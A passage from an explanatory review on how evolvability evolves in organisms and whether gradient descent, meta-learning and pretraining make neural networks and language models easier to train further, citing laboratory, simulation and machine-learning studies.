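- A larger network has 100 further inputs, each randomly 1 or −1, with a weight for each. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent spreads the correction among them, and each new weight ends up at about 0.01 or −0.01. In a new case these contributions mostly cancel, and the output is typically about 0.1 away from the correct answer.

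Both networks fit the false example perfectly, but the larger one makes much smaller errors elsewhere. Frank gives three reasons why size helps. The first, which this example shows, is that a larger network spreads errors over many small mismatches instead of concentrating them in one direction. The second is that spare parameters help a system separate real patterns from noise. The third is that many different solutions fit the data equally well in a large network, and training tends to find simple ones, which occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights.

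Frank applies this to biology by treating regulatory links as weights, past environments as training data and selection as the training method. Yeast should then generalise better than bacteria, because its gene regulation is more complex, and multicellular organisms should do better still. Older regulatory circuits should also generalise better than recent ones, which may still be in the memorising phase. Frank presents no new data, so the argument depends on how well the theory of trained networks applies to genomes.

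The argument is weakest on which of the many equally good solutions evolution reaches. In the example, the large network does well because gradient descent does not move its weights in directions that leave the loss unchanged, whereas mutation does change genes in such neutral directions. If the 101 weights drift until each has a typical size of 1, while selection keeps the answer to the training example correct, the output in a new case will typically be about 10 away from the correct answer. That is as bad as with one weight, and adding more weights makes the error larger.

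Drift need not have this effect if simple solutions occupy most of the available space, since random mutation would then usually lead to them. Populations of RNA do find common structures more easily than rare ones, but this does not show that the common solutions in a regulatory network are also those that work in new environments. A penalty on links could also limit drift, but Frank believes that biology penalises complexity only weakly.

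The simulations of evolution are also inconclusive. Kouvaris and colleagues saw error fall and then rise, but not fall again, and their networks generalised best when selection kept the number of links low. But they did not compare networks of very different sizes. Rappeport and Nitzan found that excess complexity was a disadvantage, but their organisms had at most nine adjustable values and hundreds of generations of evidence. Double descent theory also predicts that moderate complexity will do best under those conditions.

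It is also hard to tell which side of the peak a real genome is on. The peak's position depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and Frank gives no way to count the data in a lineage's history. Comparing yeast with bacteria could not isolate the effect of regulatory complexity, because the two differ in many other ways, including population size. A better test would be to evolve regulatory networks of many sizes in the same few environments, using mutation and selection instead of gradient descent, then measure how well each size copes with new environments.

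## How evolvability itself can evolve

Many of these simulated populations became better at adapting as they evolved. Evolvability also changes in nature. For example, species differ in their mutation rates, and a single mutation can alter which later mutations are useful. Biologists disagree about whether natural selection ever favours such changes because they make further adaptation possible.

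### The foresight objection

The basic objection to explaining evolvability by selection is that selection acts on present differences, while the benefits of evolvability come later. Those benefits also belong to a population or lineage. Populations and lineages die out and multiply far more slowly than individuals do, so selection among them is usually weak.

Sexual reproduction also makes it harder for evolvability to evolve, because it separates modifiers from the mutations they help to produce. A modifier is a gene that changes the rate or effects of mutations elsewhere in the genome. Suppose a rare modifier helps to produce a beneficial mutation on another chromosome. Each offspring that inherits the mutation has a 50% chance of also inheriting the modifier. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand carriers of the mutation would still have the modifier, so the spread of the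 mutation would barely increase the modifier's frequency.

Extra variation also has an immediate disadvantage, which Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a simple model in *Wanted*. Fitness falls with the square of z, the distance between a trait and its best value. Suppose a parent has a z of 2, half its offspring have 1.6 and the other half have 2.4. The first half are fitter than the parent by 4 − 2.56 = 1.44, and the second half are less fit by 5.76 − 4 = 1.76. On average, the offspring are less fit than the parent by 0.16, which is the variance of their z values. In this model, random variation lowers average fitness by its variance, however far the parent is from the optimum.

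But greater variation also makes the best offspring better. If the modifier stays with those offspring, it can spread with them even though it lowers average fitness. This needs no foresight, because selection acts on variants the modifier has already produced. The objection is therefore strongest when the benefit comes late or recombination soon separates the modifier from the variants it produced.

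### Four routes to greater evolvability

A more evolvable variant can become common in at least four ways. In the table below, "hitchhiking" means that a gene spreads because it is linked to a beneficial mutation.

| Route | Why the variant becomes common | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | It raises fitness now, and greater evolvability is a by-product | It raises fitness before any further mutations occur |
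| Drift | It spreads by chance | Evolvability rises even when survival is random |
| Hitchhiking | It stays linked to beneficial mutations that it helped to produce | The rise stops when recombination breaks the link or no beneficial mutations remain |
| Lineage selection | Lines of descent that fail to adapt die out, and more evolvable lines replace them | The rise stops when surviving lines cannot replace failed ones |

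Only hitchhiking and lineage selection favour a variant because of the variation it makes available, which biologists call second-order selection. The routes can combine. A mutation may spread at first because it is directly useful, and later because its carriers adapt faster than their competitors.

### Direct benefit

In *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, Wagner (2023) looked for mutations that raise both fitness and evolvability. If the effects of mutations simply added up, a beneficial mutation would raise the average fitness of a genotype's neighbours, the genotypes one mutation away, by as much as it raised the genotype's own fitness. Wagner therefore counted a beneficial mutation as evolvability-enhancing only if it raised the neighbours' average by more than that. For example, if a genotype has a fitness of 0.5 and its neighbours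 average 0.3, a mutation that raises its fitness to 0.6 qualifies only if the new genotype's neighbours average more than 0.4.

The data came from earlier experiments that measured the growth of bacteria with 7,882 variants of a protein, and of yeast with 4,176 variants of an RNA molecule. Evolvability-enhancing mutations made up 0.39 per cent of all mutations in the protein and 5.7 per cent in the RNA. Among beneficial mutations alone, they made up about one in 130 in the protein and one in nine in the RNA. After an evolvability-enhancing mutation, the share of possible next mutations that were beneficial rose from 21 to 36 per cent in the protein and from 34 to 51 per cent in the RNA.

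In the protein, these mutations had about the same immediate benefit as other beneficial mutations, so selection could spread them just as easily for that benefit alone. In the RNA, their average benefit was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the others, so they might lose to stronger competitors in a large population. The most effective RNA mutations tended to stabilise the molecule's folded structure. The fluorescent proteins described earlier became more evolvable in a similar way, because selection for brightness favoured better folding.

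Chance alone does not explain how common these mutations are. When Wagner shuffled the fitness values among the variants, the protein had about 300 times fewer such mutations and the RNA about three times fewer. But the analysis covered only a few positions and one environment for each molecule. It shows that a directly useful mutation can make further improvement at the same task easier, but not that it increases evolvability in new conditions.

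### Drift and the settling of new niches

Populations can drift towards mutational robustness without selection for future adaptation. Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* that populations can drift towards evolvability in a similar way. They use the looser definition of evolvability, which does not require variation to be adaptive. In their simplest model, each organism occupies a niche, which is a point on a grid, and its evolvability is the probability that a mutation will move it to a neighbouring niche. That probability starts at 0.05 for every organism and changes at random, and all organisms are equally likely to reproduce.

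The average evolvability of the 40,000 organisms did not rise over 3,000 generations, but the average per niche rose because organisms that moved more often spread further. For example, if eight organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 share the original niche and two with 0.09 have each reached a niche of their own, the average is 0.05 over organisms but about 0.07 over the three niches. A biologist who sampled one organism from each niche might conclude that selection had raised evolvability.

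In a second version, the population started with one organism, each organism had two offspring, and no niche could hold more than five. The average over all organisms now rose as well, because those that reached empty niches had more surviving descendants. Simulated robots in a maze gave similar results. Lehman and Stanley describe this as an increase without pressure to adapt, since survival within each niche was random. But a tendency to change niches led to more descendants while empty niches remained, so the increase was not pure drift. They would have expected no increase if every niche had been full from the start.

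### Hitchhiking with beneficial mutations

The clearest examples of hitchhiking are mutators, strains with a high mutation rate, often because they have lost a gene for repairing DNA. If one bacterium in 1,000 is a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate, mutators produce about 9 per cent of new beneficial mutations. If one of those mutations takes over the population, the mutator gene goes from 0.1 per cent of cells to all of them, because bacteria that do not exchange genes pass on their whole genome together.

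Mutators often take over asexual microbial populations in new laboratory environments, according to Weinreich and colleagues, but in populations that are already well adapted, variants with lower mutation rates often take over. This fits hitchhiking, because a well-adapted population has few beneficial mutations left for a mutator to spread with, while harmful mutations keep occurring.

Mutators also do worse in sexual populations, as the theory predicts, but recombination is harder to establish as the cause. In a lecture, Sniegowski (2017) discussed a yeast experiment in which mutators did worse when the yeast reproduced sexually. However, the sexual populations also went through a phase in which each cell had only one copy of every gene. This would have exposed harmful mutations that a second copy normally masks, so recombination may not have caused the difference.

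A higher mutation rate does not always speed up adaptation. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues evolved *Escherichia coli* strains with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times the normal rate, for 3,000 generations and found that high rates limited adaptation (*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, 2018).

Bacteria with similar mutation rates can also differ in evolvability. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of a long-running experiment. They compared two bacteria from a lineage that later took over the population with two from lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the losers. If that gap had persisted, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

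The researchers restarted evolution ten times from each of the four bacteria to find out whether the winners had just been lucky. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1 per cent fitter than the losers', though not every descendant of a winner was fitter than every descendant of a loser. The winners' descendants needed several mutations to get ahead, since they would still have been about 4.5 per cent behind after the first beneficial mutation on each side.

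Both groups had acquired beneficial mutations in topA, a gene that affects how DNA coils, but the mutations changed different, neighbouring positions in the protein. Mutations in another gene, spoT, later appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 restarted populations and in none of the losers'. When Woods and colleagues inserted a spoT mutation, it greatly increased the fitness of a winner and made no significant difference to a loser. Further tests showed that the losers' topA mutation removed most or all of the spoT mutation's benefit. The same spoT mutation was just as useful in the original strain as in bacteria with the winners' topA mutation, so at least for this gene, the winners had kept an opportunity to improve that the losers had lost.

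Another possible explanation is that less fit microbes tend to adapt faster, which *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* calls the rule of declining adaptability. That could explain why the winners caught up, but if how fast they adapted depended only on current fitness, they should not have overtaken the losers on average. The spoT tests also identify a specific genetic cause, although spoT mutations arose in too few of the restarted populations to explain the whole difference.

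### Lineage selection in the laboratory

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, built an experiment in which lines of bacteria had to keep adapting or die out. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of the liquid, where there is more oxygen, and the other makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives mutants that make no cellulose a place to live, and those mutants use up the oxygen below the surface, which favours mat-formers again.

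Each lineage started from a single mat-forming cell in an unshaken tube. After six days, the researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies that did not form mats. They used one such colony to start a new tube, and three days later looked for mat-formers. Because each tube started from a single colony, the required form had to arise by new mutation every time. If it did not appear, the lineage went extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

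Four populations of eight lineages went through this regime. In populations A and C, lineages that had lost a DNA repair gene took over, and their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times higher than before. In population D, all the lineages failed at the 48th transition. Population B completed 80 transitions, and a single gene became extremely prone to mutation while the mutation rate across the genome did not rise.

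This gene, called pflu0185, makes an enzyme that breaks down a chemical signal for producing cellulose. A cell with a working copy makes no cellulose, and disabling the gene turns the cell into a mat-former. Early in the experiment, mutations in many different genes caused the switches, but some of these lineages reached genetic dead ends. The gene then became hypermutable in several steps:

1. Mutations alternately weakened and restored pflu0185. Some of the restoring mutations made the cell transcribe the gene more often, which means copying it into RNA, the first step in making the enzyme. This compensated for damage to the enzyme itself. Transcription eventually reached 30 times its original level. Frequent transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation, and errors that shift how the cell reads this gene became about three times as common.
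2. The cell accidentally duplicated a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters disrupted everything after them and disabled the enzyme. The cell became a mat-former.
3. With two copies side by side, the DNA strands could more easily slip out of line during copying, which adds or removes repeats. The error rate rose a further 150-fold. Losing the extra copy restored the gene, and so did gaining two more, since 21 extra letters are a multiple of three.
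4. Some lineages accumulated as many as six copies. Their error rate in this gene was more than 10,000 times that of the original strain.

As switches through the repeat became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each transition fell from 26 to 10 per cent. A lineage's chance of surviving ten transitions would be about 5 per cent (0.74¹⁰) at the first rate and about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) at the second.

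Each of these mutations had an immediate benefit because it switched the cell to the form that current conditions favoured. This avoids the usual difficulty that a mutation for future adaptability must survive until it becomes useful. Mutations that produced the same form could affect the next switch differently, and selection among lineages acted on those differences. If failed lineages had not been replaced, all four populations would have died out early.

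In population B, lineages repeatedly returned to a single copy of the sequence, so they still depended on a fairly rare duplication. Barnett and colleagues suspected that large populations and long growth periods made an even higher mutation rate unnecessary. They therefore started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next transition. The survivors descended from lineages that had switched by gaining copies. After ten transitions, they had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

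The repeat also had a benefit the researchers had not expected. When mat-formers switched to the other form, 21 per cent of the switches involving the repeat came with additional mutations, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. At least some of these mutations were beneficial. In one lineage, two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40 per cent. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have more time to improve in other ways.

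The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats this experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product of evolution. The experiment does show that lineage selection can build and refine a mechanism for generating useful mutations. But only one of the four populations evolved that mechanism, and all four founding strains came from a similar earlier experiment. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because they strictly enforced selection among lineages, and they think such conditions are rare in nature.

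### Hypermutable genes in pathogens

The most likely natural examples are the contingency loci found in many bacteria that cause disease. These are genes with short repeated sequences that easily gain or lose copies. They often affect molecules on the cell surface, so the mutations can help some of the bacteria escape an immune response. The repeat that evolved in population B works in the same way.

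In *Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability*, Graves, Ros and colleagues (2013) studied a different mechanism in the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. The bacterium has one working gene for a surface protein and a set of unused partial copies. During an infection, it overwrites pieces of the working gene with pieces of the copies. In mice, new versions of the gene almost completely replace the old ones every 14 to 28 days. The more the unused copies differ from one another, the more new versions of the protein the bacterium can make.

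If selection favours this capacity, the unused copies should differ in ways that would change the exposed parts of the protein. Graves and colleagues compared differences that would alter the protein with those that would not, adjusting for how many of each kind were possible. In the sections that encode the exposed loops, protein-changing differences were more frequent in all 12 strains they examined, and the excess was statistically significant in ten. The sections that encode the protein's inner structure had no such excess.

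This is better evidence of selection for evolvability than a high mutation rate would be. The bacterium makes no protein from the unused copies, so a change in one of them has no direct benefit until the bacterium copies it into the working gene. Copying goes only in that direction, so successful versions of the working gene could not have created the pattern. Drift would not favour protein-changing differences either. We cannot tell from the sequences whether the pattern came from hitchhiking within an infection, selection among whole lineages, or both.

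Graves and colleagues argue that the usual objections are weaker for such pathogens. The bacteria in one host are often nearly identical genetically, so what helps the lineage usually helps the individual cell. The immune system also repeatedly attacks surface proteins it recognizes, so the ability to make new ones gives an advantage within weeks.

### Which environmental changes favour evolvability

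Simulations can test many more patterns of environmental change than laboratory experiments can. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that performed certain logical tasks received extra processing time, which let them reproduce faster. Each of two environments rewarded the tasks that the other penalised.

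After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and tested every version of it with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant (first environment) | 1 |
| Random change about every 30 generations | 16 |
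| Switch about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switch about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

Populations whose environment switched about every 30 generations had evolved towards a boundary between the two phenotypes, where one or two mutations could change one phenotype into the other. After a switch, the successful line typically had the right phenotype within a third of a generation, so mutants suited to the new environment must often have been present already.

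These experiments used a fixed mutation rate. In others, the rate could evolve, and it ended up about 125 times higher when the environment switched every 30 generations than when the environment stayed constant. Random change at the same pace also favoured higher rates. The researchers then tested evolved programs in an environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Programs from the fixed-rate experiments did about equally well whatever their history, so having many mutants suited to a familiar environment gave no advantage in the new one. Programs from the 30-generation regime whose mutation rate had been free to evolve came to perform a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Giving the fixed-rate programs the evolved mutation rates reproduced the differences between regimes.

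Past environments had thus produced two kinds of evolvability, one that helped populations return to familiar phenotypes and one that helped them find new ones. Programs in Avida reproduce asexually, and each environment strongly penalised the tasks that the other rewarded, so no program could do well in both. Kumawat and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to organisms that reproduce sexually or can sense their surroundings.

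Regularly switching between environments does not guarantee greater evolvability. *The variability of evolvability* simulated the evolution of gene networks that had to produce two alternating patterns of gene activity, using 105 different pairs of patterns. In two of the 15 pairs examined in detail, the share of offspring fitter than their parent after a switch rose over time, as expected if mutations become more useful. In two others, populations evolved plasticity instead. The starting conditions that came with each environment determined the pattern, so switching no longer required new mutations. In many cases, evolvability did not increase by any of the measures used.

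The timing of the switches was the same throughout, so the difference came from the fitness landscapes, which describe how fitness depends on the genotype. Evolution in one environment sometimes left a population with many possible mutations that were useful in the next. In other cases it left the population on a plateau, where almost no mutation changed fitness in the new environment. Mutational robustness, by contrast, generally increased when the environment varied. A study of one pair of environments can therefore show that evolvability can evolve, but not how often to expect it.

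### When selection for evolvability works

A modifier can benefit from the mutations it helps to produce only if it stays linked to them while they spread. The time a beneficial mutation needs to take over is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its fitness advantage, and Weinreich and colleagues expect little further benefit from a link that lasts longer than this. Asexual reproduction makes the link permanent, but in sexual species the modifier has to lie close to the genes it affects. If recombination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating two genes each generation, half the links remain after about 700 generations. A hypermutable repeat is almost automatically close enough, because it lies inside the gene it alters. It also confines the extra mutations to that gene, which avoids much of the damage mutators suffer.

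Selection can oppose mutators in moderately sized populations and favour them in very large ones. Suppose a new mutator has a 1 in 100,000 chance, whatever the population size, of producing a beneficial mutation that takes over before harmful mutations eliminate the mutator's line. A new gene with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N cells. The mutator is therefore less likely to take over than a neutral gene in a population of 10,000, but ten times more likely in a population of a million.

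Large asexual populations also contain many beneficial mutations at once, in competing lines. In *Evolution of Evolvability in Rapidly Evolving Populations*, Ferrare and Good calculated that this competition can strongly favour a modifier that makes future mutations more beneficial, even if the modifier itself greatly reduces fitness. But a modifier that is an evolutionary dead end can also spread to every member of the population, or reach fixation, if it has a fairly modest direct benefit. The losing *E. coli* lines might have won in this way if their early advantage had been larger or the winners' later mutations had come too late.

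The environment must also keep making past adaptations useful again, as in the simulations with alternating goals, and it must do so at a suitable pace. In Avida, when mutation rates could evolve, populations whose environment switched about every three generations ended up worse than their ancestor at evolving to perform unfamiliar tasks.

Lineage selection also requires many lines that differ in evolvability and can replace one another. Training a single neural network involves no such competition, although developers choose among models. Pathogens come closest to the laboratory conditions, because a few cells often start each new infection and their descendants must generate new variants before the immune system eliminates them. Selection for evolvability is less likely in most animals and plants, which have much smaller populations and reshuffle their genes through sex.

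## Whether gradient descent makes a network easier to train further

Gradient descent, like natural selection, responds only to present performance. Each step depends on the current loss, which has no term for how well the network will learn something else later. Competition between lineages can favour evolvability, but an ordinary training run involves only one network. If training makes that network easier to train further, it does so as a side effect.

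Suppose a network with weights a and b multiplies its input by ab, and the input is always 1. One task requires the output 1 and another requires −1. If b is 0, the output is 0 and the average squared error over the two tasks is 1, whatever the value of a. But a determines how fast the network can learn either task. With a step size of 0.5, one gradient descent step on a single task changes b to a or −a, which leaves an error of (1 − a²)². This error is 0.98 if a is 0.1 and 0 if a is 1. Gradient descent on both tasks together never changes a, because the average loss doesn't depend on a when b is 0.

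### Training that rewards later learning

Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced a method in 2017 that does change a. It is called MAML, for model-agnostic meta-learning, and it looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent will solve many tasks. With one step, it minimises the average over tasks of:

L_B(w − η∇L_A(w))

Here w is the list of starting weights, L_A is the loss on some of a task's examples, and L_B is the loss on others. MAML calculates how the loss after the update depends on w by differentiating through the update. In the example above, MAML would minimise (1 − a²)² and so raise a from 0.1 to 1.

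*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) demonstrates the difference with sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero at every point, so a network trained on the average loss does best by always outputting zero. MAML also finds starting weights whose output is close to zero, but from those weights the network closely fits a new wave after 32 gradient steps on ten sampled points.

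Another method, *Evolvability ES* (Gajewski, Clune and colleagues, 2019), rewards a network when its mutants behave in varied ways. It uses the looser definition of evolvability, which does not require variation to be useful. The algorithm makes many mutants by adding random noise to the network's weights, and records how each one behaves, such as where a simulated walking robot ends up. It then moves the original weights in the direction that makes the mutants' behaviour more varied. The resulting networks had tens of thousands of weights and adapted quickly to different tasks, and the method was competitive with MAML.

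Selection can also act on how well networks perform after learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) simulates this by training each network briefly with gradient descent, then selecting the best performers as parents. Their offspring inherit the weights from before that training, with some random noise, so evolution sets only the starting point for learning.

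One task was to learn which attributes belonged to which items. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network learned this in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Yet its loss before training was no lower than at the start of evolution. The evolved networks were also no better than untrained ones at balancing a pole, although their choices of when to push left or right resembled those of networks that had mastered the task.

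One of the journal's two reviewers questioned how much the study adds to earlier work, because its method closely resembles a 2020 version of MAML that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the starting weights. The other thought the set-up limited what the results could show, and asked for a control without selection, in which a network repeatedly trains for a few steps and receives random noise. That reviewer also noted that each experiment used a single task, whereas real evolution would prepare a brain for many. The speed-up is large, but it does not show that the evolved networks would learn an unfamiliar task faster.

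### What two ordinary steps do

Ordinary training has a weak effect that resembles MAML's. It appears when a network takes one step on each of two batches of examples. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the loss on the two batches at the starting weights w, and let H₁ and H₂ be the corresponding matrices of second derivatives. The first step moves the weights to w − ηg₁. At that point the slope on the second batch is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After the second step, the weights are therefore approximately:

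w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If the batches come in the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. By the product rule, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of g₁·g₂, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The average over both orders is therefore:

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂)

The dot product g₁·g₂ measures how closely the two batches' gradients align. A small step on one batch lowers the loss on the other by about ηg₁·g₂. The extra term moves the weights towards places where g₁·g₂ is larger, so that training on one batch helps more with the other.

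Nichol and colleagues derived this term to explain why their simpler method, Reptile, works almost like MAML. Reptile takes several steps on one task, moves the starting weights partway towards the result, then picks another task. With k steps per task, the weight of the agreement term relative to the ordinary gradient is (k − 1)η/2 in Reptile and 2(k − 1)η in MAML. In both methods, successive batches come from the same task, so the term improves learning within a task. Ordinary training usually shuffles its data, so successive batches may have little in common.

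For example, suppose the network with two weights starts with a = 0.5 and b = 0 and takes two steps with a step size of 0.05.

| Tasks of the two batches | If both slopes are measured at the start | After two successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both require 1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | a = 0.5049, b = 0.0988 |
| One requires 1, the next −1 | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 0.4949, b = −0.0013 |

When both batches come from the same task, the extra term raises a by about 0.005, which makes later learning slightly faster. When the tasks differ, it lowers a by about the same amount, which reduces the conflict between the batches by making the network respond less to either. If the two tasks keep alternating, a halves after about 70 pairs of steps, and the network then learns either task a quarter as fast.

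When both batches require an output of 1, the change in a is about 5 per cent of the change in b. With a step size ten times smaller, it would be about 0.5 per cent. Continued training on that task has a far larger effect. By the time the output reaches 1, a² + b² has risen from 0.25 to about 2, so for a given error a small step changes the output eight times as much. This is the feature learning described earlier, which comes from the ordinary gradient.

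### Two baselines for the same steps

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, seem to reach a different conclusion about the same process. They compare training with gradient flow, an idealised process that follows the slope of the full loss continuously, in infinitely small steps. On average over the order of the batches, training with small but finite steps follows the flow of a modified loss:

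L + (η/4m) × (|g₁|² + … + |g_m|²)

Here L is the average loss over m batches, and |g|² is the sum of the squares of a slope's entries. Finite steps therefore act like a penalty on steep single-batch slopes. The penalty has two parts, one for the steepness of the average loss and one for how far the batches' slopes differ from their average. The second part discourages disagreement between batches, but the penalty has no separate term that rewards agreement.

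The two results are consistent because they use different baselines. Nichol and colleagues' expansion compares two successive steps with a single move in which both slopes are measured at the start. Gradient flow keeps updating the slope as it goes, so it differs from that single move too. Over the same total distance, its weights end up at approximately:

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/4)∇|g₁ + g₂|²

Expanding the square gives |g₁|² + |g₂|² + 2g₁·g₂, so gradient flow includes the whole agreement term, (η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂). It also includes (η²/4)∇(|g₁|² + |g₂|²), which the two ordinary steps lack. The ordinary steps therefore differ from the flow by −(η²/4)∇(|g₁|² + |g₂|²), which is the penalty that Smith and colleagues found.

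The agreement term thus arises from following a slope that changes along the way, however small the steps. Finite steps add a penalty on large slopes, but small slopes do not always make learning easier. In the example with alternating tasks, gradient flow would leave a at 0.5, but the penalty lowers it.

The size of the effect in large models is unknown. Smith and colleagues assume that the step size multiplied by the number of batches is small, which they call an extreme approximation. Language models are also usually trained with methods such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's step. When Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly, networks trained with small steps became more accurate on test data. This is evidence about generalisation, but they did not measure how quickly the networks learned anything new.

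### How little it takes to redirect a trained model

Large language models can be much easier to adapt than these small terms would suggest. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it at length on general text, and then fine-tune it. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed in 2021 that fine-tuning can succeed even when confined to a few dimensions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, went further by adding one list of numbers to the output of each layer. The list was the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from the original network.

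They compared this method with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to each of the network's weight matrices. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 62.0 per cent before adaptation, 74.6 per cent with the fixed lists and 74.5 per cent with LoRA. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the fixed lists contained about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

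Gröger and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have most of the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add. Similarly, in the circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved, one mutation could switch a whole part to another prepared state. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of LoRA's change that was common to all inputs, it retained 92 per cent of the improvement on simple rules that the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input, but 74 per cent on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up cipher. Easy fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of access to existing abilities than of a general capacity to learn new ones.

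A more direct analogue of evolvability is the share of random weight changes that improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested 1,000 random changes on each of several pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The share that improved performance on a task rose with model size. The changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others. A majority vote among the best of the changed models often performed as well as standard methods of further training.

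Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicted the next point on a curve. After the network was trained on several types of curve, random changes to its weights produced varied predictions, some of which fitted a test line well. Without prior training, small changes had almost no effect on the output. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so no change could help much. Variety in the training data seems to matter, much as variety in past goals did for the evolved circuits.

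But the improvements in language models may have little to do with their weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and made each variant by adding a fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for possible next words. They then selected the best variants and combined their answers by vote, as Gan and Isola had done. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. The same number of variants with random weight changes reached 74.7 per cent.

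For strong models, a majority vote over ordinary random samples, with no selection of variants, often did about as well. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that useful variants are common near the weights of large models, but they show that the improvements can come from varied answers, selection and voting. The success of random weight changes is therefore weak evidence that pretraining makes the weights themselves easier to improve.

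### Why some base models gain more

Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much they gain from the same further training. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both received the same reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high score. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already often checked its work and went back when an approach failed, which Llama rarely did.

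When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits beforehand, it caught up. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the habits. The difference between the models was therefore largely due to the habits they already had, rather than a fixed property of their architecture.

Reinforcement learning can reward a useful behaviour only after the model produces it. If a model checks its work in one attempt out of ten, a batch of 100 attempts will contain about ten examples, but if it does so once in 10,000 attempts, most batches will contain none. Progress in reinforcement learning therefore depends on the variants that the model happens to produce, and in this respect it is closer to natural selection than ordinary gradient descent is. Pretraining can supply those variants simply because habits such as checking one's work appear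 in text and imitating them lowers the loss.

### Loss of trainability

Long training can also make a network worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that this tends to happen when the training data keeps changing, and that it happens sooner in smaller networks. Their remedy was to keep resetting some of the least active neurons during training.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent individual words. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the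 copy.

At first, most of the larger models became quicker at learning Vietnamese, presumably because some of what they had learned from other languages was useful. Eventually every model became slower. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted this formula to the point at which it began:

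T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token phases, and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train about 1.8 times as long before the decline begins. By this formula, the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers do train models for that long, such as Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But these predictions are for models far larger than those tested, and the measured effect was small enough that differences between languages often obscured it.

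The three smallest models also became slower to learn Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause of the slowdown. In a model with 27 million weights, the initial improvement had disappeared after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one after another.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause for the decline. In some models, many neurons became almost inactive. In others, the weights grew, or parts of the network that normally pick out relevant words began to treat nearly all words alike. None of these changes consistently matched the timing of the decline. The model with 12 million weights, for example, kept getting worse at learning without any further increase in inactive neurons.

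### Overtrained language models

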